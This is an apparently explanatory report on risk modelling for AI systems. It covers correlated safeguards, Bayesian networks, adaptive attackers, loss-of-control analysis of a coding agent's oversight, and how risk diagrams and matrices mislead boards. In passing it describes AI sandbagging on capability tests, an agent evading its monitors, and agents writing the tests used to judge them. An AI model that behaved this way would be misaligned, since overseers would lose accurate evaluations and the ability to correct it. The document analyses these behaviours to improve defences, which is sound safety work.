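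Murray and colleagues preserve another kind of dependence by taking all the values in each draw from the same expert. Suppose an optimist expects 10 attempts a year with a 1% success rate, and a pessimist expects 100 attempts with a 10% success rate. Keeping each expert's figures together gives 0.1 or 10 successful attacks a year, which averages about 5. Mixing the figures at random also pairs one expert's number of attempts with the other's success rate, which lowers the average to about 3.

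However, they do not model a link between the number of attackers and the probability of success, although they would expect more people to try an attack that works more often. A classifier that halves the success rate might also deter some attackers, in which case the model would underestimate how much the classifier reduces risk.

A Bayesian network can represent links like these. Each node is an event or a condition, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. Consider a network with three nodes. The first is whether a harmful request comes from a skilled attacker. Arrows lead from it to the other two, which are whether refusal training fails and whether the classifier fails. The figures are invented:

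| Source of the request | Share of harmful requests | Refusal training fails | Classifier fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attacker | 20% | 20% | 8% | 1.6% |
| Anyone else | 80% | 1.25% | 0.5% | 0.006% |
| All requests | 100% | 5% | 2% | 0.325% |

The joint figure is more than three times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the overall rates. Testing the two safeguards together would show this without a network, but the network also predicts the effects of changes.

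Suppose the company introduces identity checks that turn away half of the skilled attackers and nobody else, which removes 100 of every 1,000 harmful requests. The simple product would still use 5% and 2%, so it would predict 10% fewer harmful events. In the network, the number of harmful events falls by almost half, from 3.25 to 1.65, because the checks remove the people most likely to get past both of the other safeguards. A developer using the simple product might therefore reasonably decide that the checks were not worth introducing.

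Analysts can also use the network to update probabilities after observing a failure. If refusal training has failed, the chance that the request came from a skilled attacker rises from 20% to 80%, and the classifier's failure probability rises from 2% to 6.5%. If both safeguards have failed, the chance of a skilled attacker is over 98%. Jackson and colleagues consider the two main advantages of Bayesian networks to be that they make causes explicit and that they allow this updating, since analysts could revise their estimates after each new benchmark, red-team test or incident.

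A full network is unlikely soon. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* presents the idea as a research direction and says it would require building a robust network with many variables. The paper leaves open whether to use one large network or a separate one for each class of threshold. The number of estimates needed is a serious obstacle. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and a node with ten needs 1,024, unless the analyst makes simplifying assumptions. Jackson and colleagues add that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated estimates for these networks.

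Murray and colleagues use Bayesian networks, but they keep the links sparse so that experts have fewer questions to answer. Their cyber networks can estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but not how success at one step changes the chance of success at any other. An analyst could extend the networks by adding a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, with arrows to several steps.

### Starting from the safeguards

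Clymer and colleagues start with the safeguards themselves. If their red team has to get past refusal training and a classifier in the same attempt, the time the team needs already reflects any weakness the two safeguards share, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the correlation between them.

The test measures only the combined effect of the safeguards. To find out how much the classifier contributes, the developer would have to repeat the test without it. The method also does not carry over easily to accidents. A longer delay would not deter an agent that misreads an instruction and deletes a database, because the agent is not spending time trying to get past a safeguard.

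Safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, raise their own problem of dependence. According to Murray and colleagues, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* combines evidence about threats with evidence about how well safeguards work to produce an overall estimate of risk. They see a difficulty with this approach because a developer can be highly confident in the main claim only if it is extremely confident in every supporting claim.

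Suppose the argument needs ten claims to be true, and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the developer should be only about 60% confident in all ten together. If they are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Because the claims are in series, like non-redundant safeguards, assuming independence can make a safety case look worse than it is. The same assumption usually makes a system with redundant barriers look better than it is.

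### Why can an uncertain model give a narrow range?

The range around Monte Carlo results reflects only the uncertainty that the analyst put into the model, and it depends heavily on how the analyst represented that uncertainty. Readers can easily mistake the range for a measure of how much is known about the risk.

A model might have ten pathways, each with an expected loss of $1 million a year and a standard deviation of $0.5 million. If the simulation draws each pathway's loss independently, high draws on some pathways offset low draws on others. The expected total is $10 million, with a 90% range of about $7.4 million to $12.6 million. If all ten estimates depend on one doubtful assumption, such as how well refusal training works, they will be too high or too low together, and the range widens to about $1.8 million to $18.2 million.

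An analyst can narrow the range further without learning anything. Suppose the analyst divides the same risk into 100 smaller pathways, each with a loss of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $50,000, and again draws them independently. The range shrinks to between $9.2 million and $10.8 million. Running the simulation a million times instead of a thousand makes the output more repeatable, but the inputs are as doubtful as before.

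Murray and colleagues seem too optimistic in believing that their ranges and simulations let them make claims about total risk with high confidence, since they would not yet use their cyber results for decisions. They also point out that all their estimates could be too low at once, because every model assumes that benchmark tests reveal what an AI system can do. The testers might not have tried hard enough to bring out the system's abilities, or the system might have deliberately performed below its best, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such an error, once included, would outweigh every other parameter.

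Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tests understated the system's abilities and that the true expected loss is $50 million instead of $10 million. The average is then 0.8 × $10 million + 0.2 × $50 million, or $18 million, which is above the $12.6 million upper end of the original simulation's 90% range.

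## Can these models represent adaptive attackers and gradual harm?

The invented company's risk model assumed that thieves, like oversized fuel deliveries, arrive at a fixed rate and that each barrier stops a fixed share of them. This works for fuel deliveries because they don't depend on which valve is most likely to stick, but attackers look for weaknesses. Some harms from AI may also have no initiating event, because they build up over months in which nothing obviously goes wrong.

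### Attackers who find the weaker route

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year, split evenly between two routes. The barriers on the first route fail 1% of the time, and those on the second fail 20% of the time. The expected number of successes is 50 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.2 = 10.5. If the attackers learn which route is weaker and all use it, the expected number rises to 20, even though the barriers' failure rates have not changed.

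The fixed split also misstates how much improvements help. If the company cuts the first route's failure rate to 0.1%, the model predicts that successes will fall from 10.5 to 10.05, but the attackers, who all use the second route, still succeed 20 times. If it instead cuts the second route's failure rate to 5%, the model predicts 3 successes and the attackers achieve 5. Once the second route's failure rate drops below 1%, they will move to the first, and further work on the second will not reduce the number of successful attacks.

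An analyst who knows that all the attackers will use the second route can enter 0 and 100 attempts instead of 50 and 50, and the usual equation gives the right answer. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that analysts often can't know this. The paper criticises a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security promoted for terrorism risk. The formula is the basic equation of PRA with the probability of an attack in place of the frequency of the initiating event.

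Attackers may read the analysis and act on it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker might avoid the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they look too difficult. The third attack then becomes the most likely, which makes the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might instead try whichever attack the experts think is most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would turn out to be correct.

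Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans: plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has not defended against that plan, 200,000 if the defender has split the budget between both plans, and 100,000 if the defender has spent the whole budget on that one. An analyst with only these figures expects plan B and recommends defending against it alone. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work, there is a 40% chance that they will learn it won't and try plan A instead.

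| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker can't investigate | Expected deaths if the attacker can investigate plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget against plan B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Budget split between both plans | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence depends on what the attacker can find out, and the formula has no term for that.

Brown and Cox also give an example in which an attacker who can investigate both plans succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 60% for an attacker who can't investigate at all. The informed attacker gives up the other 28% of the time, when neither plan would work. Brown and Cox suggest that better-informed attackers may pose less risk, but fewer attacks don't mean fewer successes in this example. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a fall in attempted misuse as a sign of lower risk.

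Records of past attacks can mislead for a related reason. Brown and Cox invent a history in which type B attacks work better than type A for both skilled and unskilled attackers. Skilled attackers succeeded 50% of the time with type A and 91% with type B, and unskilled attackers 5% and 10%. But skilled attackers had used type A almost every time, while unskilled attackers had mostly used type B. Overall, 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks did, which makes type A look like the greater weakness. A defender who strengthened the defences against type A would push attackers towards the method that works about twice as often.

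### Can anyone estimate what attackers will do?

Brown and Cox were responding to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010), which defended PRA against a 2008 report by the US National Research Council. The report recommended treating terrorists as intelligent adversaries who watch the defender's preparations. Analysts would then calculate the probability of an attack from a model of the terrorists' decisions instead of asking experts to estimate it.

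Ezell and colleagues replied that every probability, whether of a terrorist attack or a valve failure, depends on what the analyst knows at the time. Analysts can estimate the probability of each attack given the present defences, then estimate it again when the defences change. Ezell and colleagues recommended showing the new estimate next to the old one, because it is very hard to tell whether the adversary has noticed the change.

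They also pointed out that governments already act on judgements about adversaries, usually expressed in words. A 1951 US intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". It later emerged that the people who wrote it had meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. A numerical estimate would at least have exposed the disagreement.

In a later letter, Ezell and Collins wrote that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have. Ezell had also dismissed Brown and Cox's cases as toy examples, and they answered that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

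Brown and Cox's examples disprove the claim that the formula reliably ranks defences, although they don't show how often it goes wrong in practice. The approach of Ezell and colleagues should work better where attacks are frequent and visible. A developer that sees thousands of attempts a week to bypass its classifier can watch attackers change tactics and update its estimates. It can't do this for model theft, which is attempted perhaps twice a year but made up 97% of the invented company's expected loss.

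### Why the nuclear regulator left out sabotage

The nuclear industry, which was the first to use PRA on a large scale, also had trouble with deliberate attacks. When the NRC adopted safety goals for nuclear plants in the mid-1980s, it excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. According to *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors* (Smith, Youngblood and colleagues, 2021), it did so because it had no basis for measuring those risks. It relied instead on deterministic requirements, which a plant must meet regardless of how likely an attack is.

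Smith and colleagues still cited this exclusion in a 2021 report for the US Department of Energy on extending risk management to security. The NRC may have changed its position since then. Even so, a developer that uses nuclear safety as a precedent for its own PRA should be careful about what it claims. That precedent supports using PRA for accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, much more strongly than for theft of the AI model.

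An AI company could also adopt the deterministic approach. For instance, it could require two people to approve any copying of the model, without first estimating how many thefts this would prevent. Smith and colleagues also review an approach that assesses each attack scenario by its difficulty and consequences. Difficulty is easier to test than frequency, and the hours a red team spends breaking a safeguard are already a rough measure of difficulty.

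### Harm that builds up without a failure

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a possible future in which people gradually lose meaningful influence over society because they depend more and more on AI. They don't estimate its probability. This loss could happen without a single decisive incident, so it would be hard to draw an event tree, which has to start from an initiating event.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a smaller version of this problem inside an AI company. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop AI's changes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm.

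Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees, event trees and bow-ties. These methods trace an accident to the failure of individual parts, so they can miss dangers that arise from how working parts interact. They also assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. The researchers rejected numerical models like those used for cyberattacks too, because nobody has an established way to divide loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of AI models' tendency to misbehave are still immature.

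The example, reconstructed from public documents, is a typical AI company that uses an agent to write the company's own software. An engineer gives the agent a task and submits the resulting code. Automated checks and a human review determine whether the code is accepted. Monitoring software examines the agent's session afterwards, so any warning may come after the code is already in use.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, draws a diagram of who can give orders to whom and what feedback they receive, and asks when each order would be unsafe. In this company, the safety team can order the agent to shut down. The order is unsafe if it comes too late, so the analyst looks for possible causes of delay. For example, the alert might wait in a queue, or the team might understand it at once but need approval to act.

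Suppose an alert takes 30 minutes to reach the team, approval takes another 20, and the agent can do serious damage in 10. The shutdown will always come too late, even if the monitoring, the team and the shutdown command all work as intended. An analyst who noticed this timing problem could include it in an event tree by giving the barrier a failure probability of 1, but STPA requires the analyst to look for such problems.

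In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the analyst first divides ordinary work into activities and records up to six things about each: its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, the resources it uses, what controls it, and its timing. One activity's output may be another's input or control. The analyst then asks what would happen if several activities were at the edge of their acceptable range at once.

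In the coding example, the activity of setting policies and permissions affects the work of the engineers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitoring staff. Over several months, staff might grant exceptions to the permissions, delete monitoring rules that never catch anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged while agents submit more and more code. Each decision could be sensible by itself, but together they weaken all the safeguards.

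In a hypothetical example, if three redundant barriers each miss 10% of dangerous changes and fail independently, 0.1% of those changes get past all three. If each barrier's miss rate gradually rises to 20%, 0.8% get past, eight times as many. A risk model that still used the old 10% rate would not show this increase.

Carlucci and colleagues found three other ways for safeguards to weaken:

- The company upgrades the agent, but the monitoring is still set up for the old one.
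- The agent writes more and more of the tests and documentation that people use to judge its later work.
- Code reviewers read the agent's explanation with the code, which makes their judgement less independent.

The case against event trees is weaker for an upgrade, because it happens on a known date and an analyst could treat it as an initiating event. The other two have no obvious beginning.

(Carlucci and colleagues also used a third method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, which examines a company's published policies as if they were an early design. It showed that the policies named someone who could expand the use of a model but nobody who could restrict it, though such a person may exist inside a company.)

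None of these methods can estimate frequencies. Carlucci and colleagues did not even rank the dangers they found, because ranking them from public information would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". They also did not establish that any of the patterns occurs at a real company, and they accept that other analysts might draw different diagrams from the same documents. A manager could learn from their results that code review may be weakening, but could not use them to decide whether a second reviewer would be worth the salary.

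FRAM analysts are supposed to watch how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had access only to published descriptions of how the work should be done. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it would be a poor guide to an agent that was deliberately evading its monitors, or to the attackers in Brown and Cox's examples.

### Letting failure rates depend on conditions

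Analysts can keep probabilities in the model if they let them change. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, built a bow-tie for a self-driving car in which each barrier's failure probability depends on the state of the car and its surroundings. Automatic emergency braking becomes less reliable as rain gets heavier, for example, and doesn't work at all if the radar has failed. The calculation is the usual one, repeated for each state:

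harmful events per year = sum over all states of (share of the year in that state × yearly rate of initiating events in that state × probability that the barriers fail in that state)

Suppose the invented company has 40 quiet weeks and 10 busy weeks a year. In a quiet week, its agents submit 2 dangerous changes and code reviewers miss 5% of them. In a busy week, the agents submit 10 and the reviewers miss 40%. Over the year, the reviewers miss 4 dangerous changes in quiet weeks and 40 in busy weeks, or 44 in total. An analyst who applied the average weekly miss rate of 12% to all 180 dangerous changes would expect only about 22 to be missed.

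In 600 simulated drives, Hartsell and colleagues found a strong correlation between their risk estimates and collisions. But the method needs a lot of data. They used 300 simulated scenes to estimate how well one barrier worked, and its effectiveness depended on six yes-or-no camera warnings and a continuous measure of how unfamiliar the scene was. The six warnings alone can occur in 64 combinations, so there were fewer than five scenes per combination on average.

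They therefore estimated the effect of each condition separately and combined the results as if the conditions were independent. For the yes-or-no warnings, they used this formula:

failure probability = (failures + 1) ÷ (tests + 2)

A barrier that passes all five of its tests in some state still gets a failure probability of 1/7, or about 14%. Hartsell and colleagues also assumed that the barriers fail independently within each state, which would be risky to assume for refusal training and a classifier.

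For code review, the relevant conditions might include the number of changes per reviewer and the number of exceptions to the agent's permissions, both of which Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking. The company would also have to plant test cases under each set of conditions. The rare combinations that cause most accidents in a mature system are likely to be the hardest to test, and Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling seldom produces them.

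A dynamic Bayesian network represents change over time by repeating the network for each period, such as a month, and using arrows to link one period to the next. Suppose all the company's code reviewers begin the year careful and miss 5% of dangerous changes. Each month, 10% of those who are still careful become careless and miss 40% from then on. After 12 months, only 28% are still careful, and the average miss rate has risen to 30%. The model gives a failure probability for every month, even though no month contains an initiating event for this decline.

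To estimate these monthly changes, the company would have to repeat the same test every month and start again whenever it changed the agent or the review process. It can also model only the declines it has thought to measure. This is a good reason to use FRAM first, since it can help the company decide what to measure even though it can't supply the rates.

### Combining attacks with accidents

Some harms happen only when an attack combines with an accidental fault. An attack-fault-defence tree is a fault tree that also includes attackers' actions and the defences against them. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) applies such trees to a cloud service for satellite operators and to Gridshield, which protects an electricity grid by reducing the power that electric cars draw while charging. An analyst can use the tree to check whether a particular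 attack is enough to bring down the grid while Gridshield is active, or to list the smallest combinations of attacks and faults that would do so with certain defences switched off.

For the invented company, such a tree might show that a malicious instruction alone can't make the agent delete a customer's records, but can if the rule-based check happens to be out of service. The company would only need to know which events are sufficient to cause which others. Soltani and colleagues gave no probabilities for the events in their Gridshield tree and left numerical analysis as an extension. Adding probabilities would require failure rates for the components and a probability for each attack, so the analyst would again have to guess what attackers will do.

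Game-theoretic models avoid that guess by calculating the attackers' best choice from their aims and options. Suppose the company has one team that can watch only one of two routes each day. Attacks on the first route succeed 10% of the time when it is unwatched and 2% when it is watched. Attacks on the second succeed 20% of the time when it is unwatched and 4% when it is watched. If attackers always split evenly between the routes, the company should watch the second every day and expect 7 of every 100 attacks to succeed. But attackers who notice this will all use the first route, and 10 of every 100 attacks will succeed.

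The company does better if it watches the second route on three days in four, chosen at random, and the first route on the others. Each route then fails 8% of the time on average, so attackers gain nothing by switching. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of choice when nobody can predict the attackers, because it makes the worst expected result as good as possible.

A game-theoretic model needs the failure rate of each route with and without the team, but not a record of how often attackers chose each route. The analyst must also know what the attackers want, which options they have and what they can observe. If the attackers can find out each morning which route the team is watching, they will use the other one and succeed 12.5% of the time. The company would then be better off watching the second route every day.

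## How can a single risk framework mislead reviewers?

A correct risk model can still mislead a regulator or company board. Reviewers seldom build the model themselves, so they have to judge how safe the company's system is from a diagram, some probabilities and a total.

### Who reviews the assessments, and what do they receive?

In the European Union, the main reviewer is the AI Office. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must send the AI Office a framework, which is a company policy for identifying, measuring and reducing risk (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The Code's request for risk modelling is in Measure 3.3 (Jackson and colleagues).

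California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, so anyone can review them. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

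The EU and California rules largely let developers choose their method, so one developer could submit an event tree, another a colour-coded risk matrix and a third a few paragraphs of prose.

AI companies' risk frameworks contain little that a reviewer can check. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores cover the companies' written commitments as of 2025, which may differ from what they do.

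Company boards may not get much independent advice either. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

### One page for the board

Suppose the invented company sends its board a one-page diagram. A line runs from "something goes wrong" to "serious harm" through four identical boxes, one each for refusal training, the classifier, the rule-based check and access control. Each box contains a failure probability. Below them is the total expected loss, $1.03 million a year, with a 90% range of $0.9 million to $1.2 million. The probabilities and the total are the same as before, so the arithmetic is correct.

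Because the boxes look alike, the evidence behind them seems alike. The classifier's 0.02 might come from thousands of tests, and access control's 0.01 from three experts' guesses. The total depends far more on the guesses. A board member who wanted to question the number with the weakest evidence couldn't tell from the page which one it was.

The single line of boxes makes the safeguards look like backups for one another, although a thief doesn't have to get past refusal training to steal the model. The board may therefore multiply all four probabilities by mistake. Even without doing any arithmetic, it may think it reasonable to drop one of the four safeguards if money is short. If it drops access control, the expected loss rises to about $100 million a year.

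A total can also fall while some people remain unprotected. Suppose the assistant leaks customers' personal data ten times a year, each leak costs $10,000, and the company has no safeguard against it. The total is then $1.13 million. If the company halves the failure rate of access control, the total drops to $0.63 million and the board sees a 44% improvement, even though the assistant still leaks personal data ten times a year.

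Reviewers may find it even harder to spot a pathway that the analyst has left out, because nothing in the diagram shows that it is missing. If the analyst had never thought of theft, the diagram would have three boxes and a total of $30,000, and it would look just as complete.

A risk framework can count one safeguard twice under different names. Suppose a company lists human approval before an agent acts and incident response afterwards as separate safeguards, each with a failure probability of 0.2, but the same two employees do both jobs. Multiplying the probabilities, as if the failures were independent, gives a 4% chance that both safeguards fail. If they usually fail because the two employees are overloaded, the true figure could be close to 20%.

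A range as narrow as $0.9 million to $1.2 million can look like a measurement. An analyst can get a range this narrow from doubtful inputs by treating them as independent, and Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models are built on this assumption. Checking it takes a lot of work, because a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related.

### Do readers notice missing branches?

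*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when part of a fault tree is missing. The tree showed reasons a car might fail to start. College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch, including one labelled "all other problems". One group saw six named causes, while two other groups saw only three of these. In the instructions, the researchers warned every group that the named causes probably didn't cover everything.

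Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
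| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "Other" if students had allowed for the missing branches | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students who saw the first pruned tree should have put almost half of all failures under "other", but they put only 14% there. They assigned most of the difference to the battery and the fuel system, which the tree still showed. A second study produced the same result, and people in it who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures were less common overall.

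Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, did somewhat better. Thirteen who saw the full tree put 6% under "other". Sixteen who saw the first pruned tree put 21.5% there, when 44.1% would have been right. They moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for the students. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics "almost as insensitive as lay persons", which seems a little harsh, though the groups are too small to measure the difference well.

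Part of the effect may come from how the question is asked. People asked to divide 100 points among several boxes may tend to spread them out, and an even spread over four boxes would put 25% under "other" however much was missing. Regulators reading a risk assessment don't usually have to fill in percentages, but few of them know AI agents as well as a mechanic knows cars, so they may find it harder to think of what is missing.

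Fischhoff and colleagues also found that presenting a branch as two separate branches made it seem more important. If the same is true of safeguards, the board may give too much credit to the two employees who appear under both "human approval" and "incident response", even if nobody multiplies the two safeguards' failure probabilities.

### Colours in the wrong order

Many organisations give reviewers a risk matrix that shows colours instead of probabilities, usually green, yellow or red for each combination of likelihood and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such a matrix can rank risks worse than chance would. (He later wrote the critique of terrorism risk analysis with Brown.)

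A simple risk matrix might divide likelihood and loss into two bands each. A likelihood above 50% a year counts as high, and so does a loss above $500,000. A risk that is high on both is red, one that is low on both is green, and the others are yellow.

- Risk A has a 40% chance each year of costing $400,000. Its expected loss is $160,000 and its colour is green.
- Risk B has a 10% chance each year of costing $700,000. Its expected loss is $70,000 and its colour is yellow.

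A reviewer who starts with the worst colour will deal with B first, although A costs more than twice as much on average.

The problem is worst when the most serious losses are also the rarest. Suppose that for every risk the company faces, the annual chance and the loss in millions of dollars add up to 0.8, as they do for A and B. Every yellow risk then has an expected loss below $150,000, and every green risk has one of at least $150,000. The matrix therefore ranks every yellow risk and green risk in the wrong order, so a reviewer comparing the two would do better by choosing at random.

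*Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009), a blog post, summarises the conditions Cox thinks a matrix should meet. Every red risk should be larger than every green one, a small change in likelihood or severity should not turn red into green, and risks of equal size should have the same colour as far as possible. The matrix above meets the first condition, because every red risk has an expected loss of more than $250,000 and no green risk does. But it handles small changes badly, because a 49% chance of losing $490,000 is green and a 51% chance of losing $510,000 is red.

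In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) looked for the same problem in real data. They used a larger matrix to classify twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. More severe infections were generally rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, so Cox's problem could have appeared, but the matrix correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones.

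Vatanpour and colleagues could produce a wrong ranking only by generating four artificial infections that followed the same trend. The matrix rated two of these as medium risks, although their calculated risk was at least 20 times lower than that of a real virus in the green category. The researchers concluded that the problem is genuine but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions without driving them.

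Another weakness did appear with the real infections, where the green category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The invented company would have a similar problem with the two-band matrix. Agent errors are frequent but each one causes little loss, while theft of the model is rare and would cause a large loss. The matrix would rate both yellow, even though the expected loss from theft is 50 times larger.

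### The Reactor Safety Study's error bands

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 gave ranges for its accident probabilities. Three years later, a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It was "certain that the error bands are understated" (quoted in Slovic and colleagues), but could not say by how much. It blamed inadequate data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty across the steps of the calculation.

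Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the study, arguing that it had most likely made reactors look about 12 times more dangerous than they were. But it also found that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13. People who disagreed about whether the central estimate was too pessimistic could therefore agree that the range around it was too narrow.

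Slovic and colleagues trace part of the problem to expert judgement. The study set its ranges using a procedure that had already produced overconfidence in experiments. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value, between 20% and 50% of the true values fall outside it. In one test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty correctly and their errors had been independent, the chance of this happening would have been less than 1%.

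The study was also hard to review. The NRC's policy statement of January 1979 repeats the Lewis group's complaint that readers had great difficulty following a line of thought through the study, which severely hampered many attempts at peer review. In some cases, the staff responsible for the study had ignored or evaded sound criticism.

An Executive Summary presented the main findings in plain language, and people widely quoted it as evidence that reactors were extremely safe. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of this summary in 1979, according to *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979). But Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his group had commended the risk assessment method. PRA now plays a major role in the NRC's regulation of nuclear plants, alongside engineering judgement.

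### Is the fault in the model or on the page?

To separate the effects of the model from those of the page's design, an analyst can ask what would happen if every number were right but the page were unchanged, and then what would happen if only the page were redesigned.

| How the board goes wrong | Would correct numbers prevent it? | Would a better page prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical boxes suggest equal evidence | No | Yes |
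| A row of barriers suggests that each backs up the others | No | Yes |
| A falling total hides an unprotected pathway | No | Yes |
| Nobody notices an omitted pathway | Yes, if the analyst finds it | Only partly |
| A narrow range looks like accuracy | Yes | Only partly |
| One safeguard gets credit twice | Yes | Only if it shows what the two boxes share |

The first three mistakes come from what the page leaves out, because the company's model already contains the missing information. The coverage table shows which safeguards act on which events, and the analyst knows where each figure came from. The other three mistakes begin in the model. A designer can't include a pathway that nobody has thought of, and adding a branch for "other" may help only a little. The students had such a branch and a warning, and they still assigned far too little to it.

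The Reactor Safety Study had problems with both its model and its presentation. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* lists flawed calculations and incomplete data in the model, and unsound comparisons with other risks in the presentation. The NRC dealt with the presentation when it withdrew its endorsement of the summary, but this did not widen the error bands.

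Presentation can cause very large errors even when no model is involved. Slovic and colleagues describe a survey in which people estimated how deadly various illnesses were. When the question asked for the death rate, the typical answer for heart attacks was about 13,000 deaths per 100,000 cases. When it asked how many people survived for each one who died, the answers implied 131 deaths per 100,000. The true figure was 16,250. The change of wording moved the estimate by a factor of about 100, as large as the range of uncertainty about the invented company's access control.

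### The case for using one framework anyway

Reviewers who reject a risk model still have to judge the risk, and unaided judgement has a poor record. In surveys by Slovic and colleagues, people thought that accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Their mistakes closely matched newspaper coverage. The two newspapers that researchers examined carried about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. A board that had read a lot about chatbots giving dangerous answers, and nothing about stolen models, might spend its budget on preventing those answers. With the company's model, the board would at least know that theft accounted for 97% of the expected loss.

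These surveys compared people's estimates with death records. They can't show how much a risk model would help, because they didn't compare people who had one with people who didn't.

Paté-Cornell gives two reasons for preferring numbers to verbal judgements of risk. Words do not allow a rational comparison between risks, which matters when a company has one budget for several dangers. Verbal assessments also tend to overlook dependence. Her example is a "perfect storm", in which three storms met off the coast of Maine and did much more damage than they would have one after another. Someone who described each storm as "serious" would have missed this. An analyst who has to write down the probability of a second failure given the first at least has to think about the connection.

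A shared framework also shows which disagreements matter. Two experts may both call a successful theft "unlikely" even though one puts access control's failure probability at 0.001 and the other at 0.1. Their totals in the model differ by almost $10 million a year, so the board knows it needs better evidence about that probability. Jackson and colleagues argue that building a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it exposes hidden assumptions and gaps in the evidence.

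Cox's argument also supports using numbers. The matrix ranked risk B above risk A because it didn't distinguish a 10% chance from a 40% chance. Multiplying the original figures would have given the right order. Numbers would help in the companies' safety frameworks for the same reason. Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable", but critics can challenge a limit of $2 million a year in expected losses.

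*Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) argues that a probability can look complete and objective even though somebody has chosen what to count. The invented company's total adds together a theft, which costs the company money, and a harmful answer, which may injure a stranger who never agreed to the risk. The model cannot determine whether a dollar of one should count the same as a dollar of the other. The paper also warns that lengthy risk analysis can leave a hazard in place while critics struggle to prove that it is unacceptable. It accepts that engineers need probabilities. Its objection also applies to unstructured judgement, because a board that decides without a model still chooses whose losses to count but doesn't have to record that choice.

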